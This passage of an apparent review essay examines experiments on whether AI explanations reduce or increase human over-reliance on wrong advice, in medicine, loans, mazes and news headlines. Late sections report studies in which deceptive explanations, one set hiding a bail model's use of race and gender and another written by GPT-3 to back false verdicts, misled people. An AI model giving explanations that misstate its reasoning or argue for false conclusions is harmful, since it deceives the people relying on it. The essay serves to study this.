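The paper is an unfinished draft, and it reports these effects inconsistently. Its abstract gives a gain of 4.3 points when the advice was right and a loss of 4.6 when it was wrong, but a later analysis gives 6.0 and 4.4. Khanna and colleagues report an overall gain of 3.2 points, which matches the second pair (0.73 × 6.0 − 0.27 × 4.4 = 3.2). The abstract's pair gives a gain of 1.9 (0.734 × 4.3 − 0.266 × 4.6 = 1.9). With either pair, students became more accurate on average but also more likely to be misled, as the accuracy rule predicts for persuasion by a system that is usually right.

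The effect of an explanation depended heavily on whether the advice contradicted the student's first diagnosis. When both were right, an explanation raised accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. Students who started with the wrong diagnosis and received correct advice gave the right final answer 74.6% of the time without an explanation and 88.4% with one, a gain of 13.8 points. For students who started with the right diagnosis and received wrong advice, accuracy was 35.7% without an explanation and 21.3% with one, a loss of 14.4 points. When the advice contradicted the first diagnosis, explanations therefore moved students towards the advice by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong.

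However, the wrong advice alone did more damage than the explanations added. Students who were right at first had rated the correct diagnosis at 79.9% on average before they saw the wrong advice, and advice without an explanation cut this by more than 40 points. A hospital that removed the explanations would still have most of its over-reliance.

Seeing probabilities gave students some protection against wrong advice, but explanations weakened this protection. Without explanations, students who received wrong advice gave the correct diagnosis 18.2% of the time if they saw probabilities and 10.4% of the time if they saw a single diagnosis. With explanations, the figures were 11.6% and 7.3%, so the advantage of seeing probabilities shrank by nearly half. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a list of reasons turns an uncertain recommendation into a convincing story.

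The experiment also divided the students by skill and confidence. Skilled but unsure students gained 3.6 points from explanations of right advice and lost 12.4 from explanations of wrong advice. Weighting these figures by how often the advice was right gives a net loss of about 0.7 points, although the paper reports a gain of 1.0. It would be troubling if explanations mainly misled good doctors who are open to doubt. But the difference between more and less skilled students was not statistically significant at the 5% level, so the result needs to be checked in another experiment.

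### Inferring how accurate people think the advice is

Khanna and colleagues inferred how accurate students thought the advice was from how far the students moved their estimates, rather than asking them. To do this, they used Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in response to evidence.

Suppose a student first gives probability *q* to the diagnosis that the system then recommends. If the advice has accuracy *m*, and its errors are spread evenly over the other four diagnoses, her new probability should be

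*qm* / [*qm* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *m*)/4].

If she actually moves to *s*, the formula can be turned round to find the accuracy that would justify the move:

*m* = *s*(1 − *q*) / [*s*(1 − *q*) + 4*q*(1 − *s*)].

For example, a student who starts at 30% should move to about 82% if the advice is 73% accurate. If she moves to 90% instead, she is treating the advice as 84% accurate.

When the advice was right, students treated it as 83.9% accurate without explanations and 88.2% accurate with them, so explanations added about four points. When it was wrong, the figures were 75.8% and 79.2%, so explanations added about three. The overestimate highlighted in the abstract, 15.2 points, is for explained advice that was right, but students also overestimated such advice by 10.9 points without an explanation.

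The inference has two weaknesses. First, students knew from the instructions only that the advice was more than 70% accurate. A guess of 80% was reasonable, so part of the apparent over-trust may be a fair reading of vague information. Second, the formula assumes that students learn only which diagnosis the system recommends. An explanation also points to particular symptoms, and a student who had overlooked one of them has a reason to change her mind even if her opinion of the system stays the same.

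Khanna and colleagues also claim, on weak evidence, that explanations left students less able to tell good advice from bad. They measure this by how far students revised their probabilities. They write that the gap between revisions after right and wrong advice shrank, but in their table it grew from 0.204 to 0.258. In any case, students revised more after wrong advice, probably because it contradicted them more often, so the gap isn't a good measure of whether they could tell the two apart. The results fit a simpler account in which explanations made all advice more persuasive.

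### Explaining only above a confidence threshold

Khanna and colleagues propose "contingent transparency", or showing explanations only in some circumstances. In the main version, the system explains its advice only when its confidence is above 85%. They assume that this happens in 45% of cases and that the advice is right in 91% of those. They estimate that this rule would raise accuracy by 3.8 points over giving no explanations, compared with 3.2 points for explaining everything. Another version would give explanations only to less skilled users.

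No student worked under this rule. The estimate comes from a simulation, and it is hard to reconcile with the experiment's own results. Under the rule, students would see explanations of right advice in about 41% of all cases and of wrong advice in about 4%. If the explanations had the same average effects as in the experiment, the gain would be

0.41 × 6.0 − 0.04 × 4.4 ≈ 2.3 points,

which is less than the gain from explaining everything. The reason is that advice below the threshold would still be right about 58% of the time. With effects of 6.0 and 4.4 points, an explanation raises expected accuracy whenever the advice has a better than 42% chance of being right. (With the effects in the abstract, the break-even point is 52%.) To reach 3.8 points, explanations would have to work much better in high-confidence cases than they do on average. They might, but the paper doesn't show it.

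A better argument for a threshold is that wrong diagnoses can do serious harm. On the same figures, withholding explanations below the threshold is worthwhile once a point lost on wrong advice matters about twice as much as a point gained on right advice, which is easy to believe of a missed heart attack. But doctors would soon notice that a missing explanation means the system is unsure. This could make them more careful, or it could make them trust explained advice even more, and a simulation built on average effects can't show which.

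### Experiments with weaker effects

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that explanations had little or no effect on over-reliance, or reported signs that they reduced it, but the evidence for a reduction is fragile.

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group worked alone. Another saw the system's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy of 83%. Four more groups also saw an explanation: similar examples, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals. The system was right in only five of the eight cases because the researchers wanted to give people plenty of chances to over-rely on it.

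Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. The system's confidence had a much clearer effect, with people following confident predictions more often. In an unplanned analysis, Cau and Spano found that counterfactuals widened the gap between reliance on right and wrong predictions, as a useful explanation should. This effect seems plausible, since a counterfactual prompts the user to consider how the case could have gone the other way. But with four types of explanation and several outcomes, one favourable result by chance would not be surprising. Each person also saw only three wrong predictions.

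A second paper by the same researchers, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), compares two types of explanation. It combines data on 242 people from the loan task and a job-screening task, all of whom had seen either reasons for the individual prediction or a more general account of how the model worked. The analysis also considered each person's need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys hard thinking. When the system's prediction was wrong and its confidence was low, reasons for the individual prediction reduced over-reliance among people low in need for cognition and increased it among people high in it. Keen thinkers may therefore be easier to mislead with detailed reasons, but the result rests on only 133 decisions. Because no group saw predictions without explanations, the study also can't show whether either type is better than none.

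*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports both a benefit and a harm. The 200 participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, first alone and then with the system's recommendation. About half of them also saw feature attributions. The model was originally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered its inputs so that it was right half the time.

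On average, participants switched from a right answer to wrong advice about once each, and from a wrong answer to right advice 0.6 times. Seeing explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with switching to wrong advice and 0.039 with switching to right advice. Neither correlation is distinguishable from zero in a sample of 200, so the experiment found no clear effect of explanations on reliance.

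The reported benefit and harm come from a statistical model of how people's perceptions of the system linked seeing explanations to following advice. People who saw explanations rated the system as somewhat more transparent. Those who rated it as more transparent also tended to consider it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both of these judgments were associated with following more wrong advice. After the model adjusted for them, higher perceived transparency was associated with following less wrong advice, which is the supposed reduction in over-reliance. Overall, people who found the system more transparent followed more correct advice and more wrong advice, and the two increases were almost the same size.

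These links could have another cause. Matschak and colleagues assigned explanations at random, but they couldn't assign the feeling that a system is transparent. An inclination to like technology may lead someone both to call the system transparent and competent and to follow its bad advice. People may plausibly check less when they hold the system responsible, but testing this would require an experiment that changes responsibility directly.

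Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, found a large effect. They asked 283 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. People answered first, then saw the suggestion of a system that was right in 11 of 15 cases. The suggestion appeared either alone or with one of three explanations: highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a text. All three showed how much each feature mattered.

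When the system disagreed with people's first answer, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Highlighting made no reliable difference to switching, but charts and text made it much more likely. Text was especially persuasive for people with no experience of AI, who switched almost as often when the system was wrong (73.3%) as when it was right (76.7%). People with experience of AI did better with text, switching 51.1% of the time when the system was right and 36.9% when it was wrong. With bar charts, however, they switched to wrong answers slightly more often than to right ones.

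These comparisons are less reliable than they look. Spillner and colleagues tested the charts and text in a later round than the highlighting and the bare suggestions, using a different system with the same accuracy, so some of the difference could come from the particular errors each system made. They also abandoned their original plan and explored the data instead, after discovering that many participants weren't reading the explanations. In one case they hid an instruction in the explanation, and 87% of the participants who passed an ordinary attention check missed it. The system agreed with everyone's first answer in that case, which probably gave them little reason to read on. Participants generally spent about half as long on the system's suggestion when it agreed with them.

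### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause can explain the pattern.

| Experiment | Explanation | Own answer first | Learned the right answer | Effect on acceptance of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alufaisan and colleagues | Short rule | No | After each decision | None detected |
| Khanna and colleagues | Medical reasons in words | Yes | After each case | Increase |
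| Cau and Spano, loans | Four types | No | In practice only | None clear; possible decrease with counterfactuals |
| Spillner and colleagues | Highlighting, chart or text | Yes | Never | Increase in some groups with charts or text |
| Matschak and colleagues | Feature attributions | Yes | Never | None detected |

The form of the explanation is one likely cause. The clearest increases came from explanations in words, and in the medical experiment these explanations linked the advice to the patient's symptoms in a way that students had been trained to find convincing. A rule about someone's age and capital gains is a weaker argument. Alufaisan and colleagues noticed a similar division in earlier research. Explanations improved accuracy in two studies that used hotel reviews and pictures of food, which people can judge intuitively, but not in studies that used data about loans, incomes, house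 prices and criminal records.

The effect of an explanation also depends on whether the person already agrees with the advice. Explanations had large effects on medical students who disagreed with the advice and almost none on those who had already reached the same correct diagnosis. Averaging the two groups together can make a strong effect look weak. Experiments can separate them by recording people's first answers. However, Spillner and colleagues found that the longer people had spent on their first answer, the less likely they were to give it up.

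Some of the null results are probably due to small samples. An explanation that changes accuracy by four or five percentage points over a few thousand decisions will often have no detectable effect in an experiment with 50 people who each see three errors. So the experiments that found no effect don't contradict the medical one, but they make it unlikely that explanations in the form of rules or feature attributions have a large effect, good or bad, on everyone.

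### Paid volunteers, short sessions and chosen errors

Random assignment makes these experiments good at showing that explanations can change people's decisions. They are much less informative about how often explanations mislead people at work.

Most participants were new to the task and had little to lose. Alufaisan and colleagues paid people $4 to make 60 practice and test decisions, which took a median of 18 minutes. Cau and Spano describe their loan task as high-stakes because it paid a bonus of 12 pence for each correct decision. A loan officer who is accountable for bad loans may read explanations more carefully. She may also be busier, and may have seen so many explanations that she no longer looks at them.

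The researchers also decided how often the system would fail. At its original 98% accuracy, the car-price model would have made a mistake in only about one in five sessions of 12 cars, too few to study. Raising the error rate fixes this, but participants who see an error every few minutes may become suspicious. People who see one a month at work may stop looking for errors, so over-reliance there could be worse than in an experiment.

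The choice of errors matters as much as their number. In the loan task, people accepted about 77% of the wrong predictions and 69% of the right ones, so they did worse than chance at telling the two apart. But one of the three wrong predictions was very plausible, and people accepted it 85% of the time, while one of the right ones looked so doubtful that people accepted it only 44% of the time. With a different set of eight applications, the same people could have seemed quite discerning, so the result need not mean that people judge loans this badly in general.

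A session of 15 cases also cannot show what happens over months of use. Khanna and colleagues point out that doctors might gradually learn from explanations when to trust a system, which would mean the experiment underestimates the benefit of explanations. Doctors might also lose the habit of thinking through a case themselves, a harm that the experiment would underestimate.

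## Experiments that change what the explanation says

Comparing people who see an explanation with people who don't can show that explanations change decisions, but not why. People may have read the explanation and found it convincing, or barely looked at it and been reassured just by seeing that there was one. To separate these possibilities, researchers keep the prediction the same and vary the explanation. Some participants see a genuine explanation, and others see one that is empty, random or wrong.

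There are two main accounts of why an explanation might persuade people without informing them. The first is that people treat any explanation as a sign of competence, much as a doctor's technical terms can reassure a patient who doesn't understand them. If so, an empty explanation should work about as well as a real one. The second is that people skip an explanation and accept the prediction when checking the explanation would take more effort than it is worth. If so, over-reliance should fall when explanations become easier to check, and an explanation that nobody reads should have no effect.

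### Requests at a copying machine

The idea that a reason can work without any content comes from an experiment on favours between strangers. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) studied 120 adults who were about to use a copying machine at a New York university. An experimenter asked to use it first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard either a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which the researchers called "placebic".

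The experimenter had either 5 or 20 pages to copy. The request counted as small if the other person had more pages than the experimenter, and as large if they had fewer. People who paid attention to the words should have treated the empty reason like no reason, while people who habitually granted any favour that came with a reason should have treated it like the real one.

| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
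|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9 of 15 agreed (60%) | 14 of 15 (93%) | 15 of 16 (94%) |
| Large | 6 of 25 agreed (24%) | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 24 (42%) |

Any reason seemed to be enough when the request was small. When it was large, the empty reason had no effect, and only the real one appeared to help, although that difference was not quite statistically significant. Langer and colleagues concluded that people act on habit until agreeing takes some effort, and then start to think.

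The study is too small to support the claims later writers have based on it. The small-request result depends on five more people saying yes. The statistics blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) calculates that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points across both sizes of request, with a standard error of 11. The contrast between small and large requests, which the conclusion requires, was 33 points with a standard error of 19. Many writers also leave out the large requests. The post quotes the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who described the study as showing that people accepted almost anything in the form of an explanation.

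Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, ran similar experiments and did not reproduce the result. In one, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when the reason was feeling really sick, so they were evidently listening to the reason. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That is a fair reading of their own table, but much weaker than the claim that any reason will do. We can also infer little from it about a doctor choosing a treatment, whose situation is more like the large request than the small one.

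### Empty and random explanations of predictions

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They asked 30 people to use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanations chose it. Four of the ten who saw placebic explanations did, as did four of the ten who saw real ones. One placebic explanation was that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". When participants rated their trust in the algorithm and its recommendations, the median was 3 out of 5 with no explanations, 4 with placebic explanations and 5 with real ones.

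This supports the view that people take any explanation as a sign of competence, but less strongly than it first appears to. If the explanations made no difference, a split as uneven as none against four would occur about 9% of the time by chance. The placebic text also wasn't quite empty, because it included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise. The four in the other group mentioned the app's high certainty, which only the real explanations included.

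Eiband and colleagues' most useful proposal is to compare real explanations with placebic ones as well as with none. Otherwise, an experiment can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation at all.

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, made a similar comparison with many more people. Participants tried to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Without help they were right 51.1% of the time, no better than guessing, while the model was right 87% of the time. Some participants saw the model's prediction with a heat map that shaded the ten words that most influenced it. Others saw the prediction with ten words shaded at random.

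People who saw random shading were significantly more likely to follow the model than people who saw the verdict alone. They agreed with the model 73.4% of the time, compared with 78.7% for people who saw the real heat map. Each condition had 80 people who judged 20 reviews each, so this is much stronger evidence than the salad study. The effect of random shading can't have come from its content, and this favours the sign-of-competence account. But the real heat map raised agreement by about five more points, which shows that content mattered too.

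It is less clear that the real heat map helped people judge the verdicts. People agreed with right verdicts more often than with wrong ones in every condition, but the difference was statistically significant with the random map and not with the real one. Only about 200 of the 1,600 decisions in each condition involved a wrong verdict, so the experiment was poorly suited to detecting a difference.

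Lai and Tan also told some people that the model was about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing between two answers. Yet these people followed the model more than people who heard nothing about its accuracy. The effect disappeared when Lai and Tan added that 50% meant being right 5 times out of 10. People apparently took a technical detail as a recommendation until someone explained it.

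By contrast, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, found no detectable effect from either good or bad explanations. The 1,058 participants guessed people's ages from photographs. Most saw a model's guess, and some also saw a saliency map. The genuine maps highlighted mainly the eyes and lines on the face. Other maps came from a faulty model that had learned to use the background, or consisted of random blotches near the edge of the picture. The guesses shown to participants always came from the same good model.

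| What people saw | Average error in years | Rating of the maps, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | – |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | – |
| Guess and genuine map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and faulty map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

People rated how reasonable and easy to understand the maps were. Maps with blotches on a wall scored almost as well as maps that highlighted wrinkles. But no type of map reliably brought people's guesses closer to the model's, as a sign of competence should have done. Introducing the model as a fallible teammate called Pat, with a picture of a robot, led to the same average error as showing the genuine maps.

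Participants' comments suggest that many gave the maps little weight. One noticed that the model was bad at finding faces but accepted its guesses because the ages sounded about right. This is reasonable when people can look at the face themselves. However, the result is not precise enough to rule out a loss of trust. With about 83 people per condition, the random maps could have moved participants' guesses up to a year and a half further from the model's.

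Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, varied the quality of the system as well as that of the explanation. They recruited 327 people, 286 of whom gave usable answers. Each person labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not, then labelled them again with help from a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. The classifier's answer came with four highlighted words that had influenced it, four random words or no highlighting. Afterwards, participants rated their trust on a questionnaire, where higher numbers mean more trust:

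| Classifier's accuracy | No highlighting | Genuine highlighting | Random highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected the ratings more than the explanation did. Highlighting never raised the ratings, and random highlighting lowered them for the medium-accuracy classifier. If people took any explanation as a sign of competence, highlighting should have raised them.

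People's actions were harder to interpret. With the most accurate classifier, they switched from a right label to the classifier's wrong one 6% of the time without highlighting, 17% with random highlighting and 36% with genuine highlighting. These percentages represent only about two, five and twelve people, because each condition had around 32 people and each person had only about one chance to be misled. With the 76% classifier, each person had three or four chances, and the rates were almost identical, at 11%, 13% and 12%.

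Accuracy probably mattered so much because most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive, so they can see when a classifier is wrong. Participants in the hotel experiment couldn't judge the reviews unaided, and random shading did sway them. Perhaps people look for signs of competence mainly when they can't judge the output directly. Comparing these two experiments can't settle this, because their tasks, systems and participants also differed.

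### The feeling of clarity

Nguyen (2021), in *The Seductions of Clarity*, describes how an explanation can also persuade by feeling clear. He argues that in everyday life people use this feeling as a signal that they have investigated something enough. The signal is often a good one because the feeling normally comes with understanding, which makes a subject easier to think about. But people can have the feeling without understanding, and someone who wants to mislead them can create it deliberately so that they stop asking questions before they find the flaws.

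For predictive systems, the argument implies that a coherent explanation should mislead people more than an empty one, because the effect depends on how well the reasons fit together, whether or not they are true. A list of symptoms that leads neatly to a diagnosis may stop a doctor from looking for alternatives, while a few randomly highlighted words are unlikely to make anything seem clear.

The hotel experiment fits this to some extent, since real heat maps persuaded people more than random ones. So do some answers from the nutrition study. Eight of the ten people who read placebic explanations, which told them almost nothing, agreed that they had understood how the app processed the data, compared with six of the ten who read real explanations and two of the ten who read none. But neither experiment measured whether people stopped looking for mistakes sooner, which is the central claim.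 Testing it would require recording how long people search, or how many alternatives they consider, after explanations that differ only in how clear they seem.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, see over-reliance as a strategic choice that people can make without being aware of it. Someone given a prediction can accept it, solve the problem alone or use the explanation to check it. Accepting takes no effort but gives a wrong answer whenever the system is wrong. People choose the option that seems to offer the best return for their effort.

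The researchers describe this model in words, but a simple version in symbols makes its consequences easier to see. Let *B* be the value of a right answer, *e* the chance that the system is wrong and *c* the cost of checking. If checking always catches and corrects a mistake, it is worthwhile when

*eB* > *c*.

Suppose the system is wrong one time in five. If a right answer earns 50 cents, checking is worth up to 10 cents of effort. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth at most a fifth of a cent, and hardly anyone will bother. An explanation helps by lowering *c*, the effort of checking. It won't help much if the task is so easy that *c* is already low, or if following the explanation is as much work as doing the task. The formula also implies that people will check less as systems improve, because *e*, the error rate, falls.

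Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the model in five online studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated system whose accuracy was usually 80%. The explanation was a path from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a careful reader could always spot the mistake.

1. With 340 people, highlighting the path on the maze made no reliable difference in small or medium mazes. In the largest ones, which measured 50 squares by 50, it reduced over-reliance.
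2. Another 170 people got the path in words, such as "left, up, right". In medium and large mazes they over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted path. They did no better or worse than people without an explanation.
3. For 31 more people, the researchers made mistakes in large mazes easier to see, by ending the path at the wall or turning it blue beyond the wall. Nobody who saw the blue version accepted a wrong answer, but this group had only 15 people, who saw three wrong answers each.
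4. In a study of 114 people, over-reliance was lower when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.
5. The last 76 people chose between more pay and an easier task with an explanation. They gave up more pay for a highlighted path than for a written one, and more in medium mazes than in small ones.

The second study counts against the idea that people treat any explanation as a sign of competence. The written directions were long and detailed, so they should have reassured people, but they had no effect. The test was not entirely fair, though, because the researchers wanted to keep trust constant. They gave no figure for the system's accuracy, called its answers "suggestions" and stressed that people could reject them. People had also seen the system make mistakes in practice rounds. A page of reasons might increase trust more if the system had a hospital's name on it.

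Vasconcelos and colleagues also use their model to reinterpret the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. They suggest that judging whether a review is positive was too easy for explanations to save any effort, and that the explanations of law school questions were too hard to follow. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results and have no measure of how much effort people made.

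The cost-benefit model can explain why explanations often fail to help, but not so easily why they do harm. Someone who skips an explanation should accept wrong answers as often as someone who never received one. But the medical students in the experiment by Khanna and colleagues were more likely to adopt a wrong diagnosis when it came with reasons. The model can account for this only if people read enough of an explanation to be persuaded but not enough to find the flaw.

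### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they let a person verify the system's answer, and that describing how the system reasoned is of no use in itself. It adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the form of the explanation.

A maze is an exception, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall is right however the system found it. A loan prediction is more typical. A list of the features that counted against an applicant may tell the loan officer how the model reached its prediction, but she can't use it to confirm that the applicant won't repay. Here the argument goes beyond the cost-benefit model, because no amount of effort or extra pay would let her check something that hasn't happened yet.

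The experiments mostly fit the idea that explanations reduce over-reliance when people can use them to check the answer. Highlighted paths let people check the exits of large mazes, and over-reliance fell. Shaded words can't prove that a review is fake, and a map of someone's wrinkles doesn't reveal their age. Neither explanation clearly helped people reject wrong answers.

Fok and Weld's "only" is probably too strong. Highlighting the snow in pictures of wolves showed students that the classifier was unreliable, even though it could not confirm that any particular animal was a wolf. Their claim is more convincing for people who have to decide one case at a time.

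Users can also verify parts of many explanations, which can mislead them. Suppose a system cites a fever and a high white blood cell count to support its diagnosis. A doctor can confirm both in the patient's records, and may then feel that she has checked the diagnosis. But the same findings could support a different diagnosis, and the explanation doesn't help her with symptoms it leaves out.

### What people conclude from misleading explanations

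An explanation can also be wrong about the system itself. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to use it in bail decisions. The model used race and gender, the two features the students had most clearly rejected in an earlier survey. Some students saw the model itself, and others saw one of three explanations of it. All three explanations matched the model's predictions at least 97% of the time but gave different reasons for them.

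| What students saw | Share who trusted the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Explanation that included race and gender | 10% |
| Explanation without race or gender | 70% |
| Explanation without race or gender that cited past jail terms and missed court dates | 88% |

With roughly ten students in each group, the exact percentages mean little, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The jump from about 10% to 70% or more is too large to dismiss as chance. It doesn't fit the sign-of-competence account, since almost no students trusted the model when its explanation mentioned race and gender. The students also seem to have read the explanations, since they could take as long as they liked and their written comments show that they cared about whether race and gender appeared.

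The students drew a false conclusion from the explanations because they could not compare them with the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six others explore the model's behaviour by asking for different explanations, such as how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group is tiny, but the result fits Fok and Weld's argument. The students had to judge a whole model, so they needed to verify the explanation rather than a single prediction.

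*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on misleading reasons for single answers. The 589 participants rated how true news headlines were on a scale from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their rating, which produced 11,780 observations. Some participants saw only a verdict, such as "This is false", while others also saw reasons written by GPT-3, an OpenAI language model already several generations old when the paper appeared. Some of the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

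A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points, and an explanation lowered it by a further 0.72. As with the medical students, the wrong answer caused most of the harm, and the explanation added to it.

People must have read these explanations, because the explanations added to the effect of the verdict. Danry and colleagues also found that logically invalid explanations, whose reasons don't support their conclusion, were less persuasive than valid ones. This is closer to Nguyen's argument, since coherent reasons persuaded people even though the conclusion was false. It also agrees with Fok and Weld's, because a reader can see whether an argument is coherent but may have no way of checking its facts.

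Danry and colleagues gave participants a cognitive reflection test, which measures how well people resist an intuitive wrong answer. High scorers were not reliably less affected. People who trusted AI more were more easily misled by a wrong verdict given without an explanation, but the extra effect of an explanation was no larger for them. This is some evidence against the idea that explanations work by making a system seem competent.

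The paper's title refers to a different comparison, between deceptive and honest explanations. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, deceptive explanations moved people's ratings 0.40 points further for true headlines and 0.29 points further for false ones. This need not mean that false reasons are more convincing than true ones, because someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. Comparing wrong verdicts with and without reasons avoids this problem, since both push ratings in the same direction.

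## Experiments on felt understanding and felt control

An explanation can change how people judge both the system and themselves. In the nutrition app study, most people who read placebic explanations thought they understood how the app processed their data, although the text told them almost nothing. People who wrongly feel they understand a system may stop checking it, and if they wrongly feel in control of it, they may expect to be able to step in when it fails.

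### The illusion of explanatory depth

Many people believe they know how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, which means believing that you understand how something works better than you do. The psychology paper *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they measured it:

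1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zips and can openers.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

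Participants rated their understanding of mechanisms lower after explaining them than before. They overestimated this understanding more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta, so the illusion is not just general overconfidence.

Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes. People can see and name the parts of a device, and mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They rarely have to explain mechanisms, so they seldom discover what they don't know. They also have no clear standard for a complete explanation, as they do for naming a capital city. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that "How does this work?" can mean either "How do I use this?" or "What is the mechanism?" Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants to know what to press, not how radio waves carry sound. People may therefore rate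 their ability to use a thing when the researcher is asking about its mechanism.

A fall in ratings doesn't measure the illusion precisely, however. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments in which trying to explain one thing, such as a zip, also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things, such as how snow forms. Failing to explain a zip may make people feel ignorant in general. Ratings also tend to fall the second time people give them, even if nothing happens in between, so two of the experiments included a comparison group that gave ratings twice without explaining anything.

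### Learning a model from feature attributions

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) adapted the procedure to a model that predicted whether borrowers would miss a loan payment. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the model's prediction for each. The explanations were feature attributions from SHAP, a widely used method based on game theory. SHAP starts from the average risk, here 32%, and adds or subtracts percentage points for each feature so that the total equals the prediction. For one applicant, it subtracted seven points for having three or more dependants. Red shading marked features that raised the risk, and blue marked those that lowered it.

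These numbers are easy to read, but they don't show how features combine. Suppose a model predicts higher risk for self-employed applicants only if they live in rural areas. For a self-employed rural applicant, SHAP would divide the extra risk between the two features, and a reader might conclude that each is risky by itself. One of Chromik and colleagues' participants did notice that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, but such rules of thumb often left out another feature that mattered, such as gender. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reviews other studies in which people took explanations to mean something the designers did not intend.

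Chromik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with 40 people whom a moderator supervised by video call and with 107 people who worked alone online. Everyone explored the explanations, wrote 50 to 100 words on how the model behaved, took a test and saw their results. The online group had first spent time with the predictions alone. After each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7:

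| Stage just completed | Supervised | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Saw predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Wrote down how the model behaves | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Took the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five ranges the model's prediction would fall in, and two asked which of three applicants the model would rate most or least risky. Supervised participants got 2.85 right on average and online participants 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing.

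Writing an explanation was enough to lower the supervised group's confidence, but the online group stayed confident until they saw their scores. The online group also spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with almost ten for the supervised group. Asking hurried users to explain a model to themselves may therefore do little unless they also find out whether they are right.

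The study shows that people overrated their understanding, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations caused this. The online group already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanation. Their ratings rose by 0.42 points after they explored the explanations, though some of that rise could have come from the extra time with the data. The ratings later fell by 1.11 points, so most of the overconfidence was there from the start. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) later proposed that the illusion extends to decision-making, and that people feel they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones when both are black boxes.

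The test was also stricter than the rating scale. A rating of 4 meant understanding which features mattered more than others, and someone who understood that could still fail to predict a risk to within 20 points. Everyone who took the test had seen explanations, so it can't show how much people learned from them. The study also had no group that re-rated their understanding without doing the writing and the test, a comparison that Meyers and colleagues' results suggest is important.

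Explanations don't always make people feel that they understand more. In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the system's output less well than people who saw no explanation. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested explanations of a system that uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing which settings to try next. Pictures, rules and sentences all raised people's overall trust without raising their scores on the questionnaire's section on understanding and predictability.

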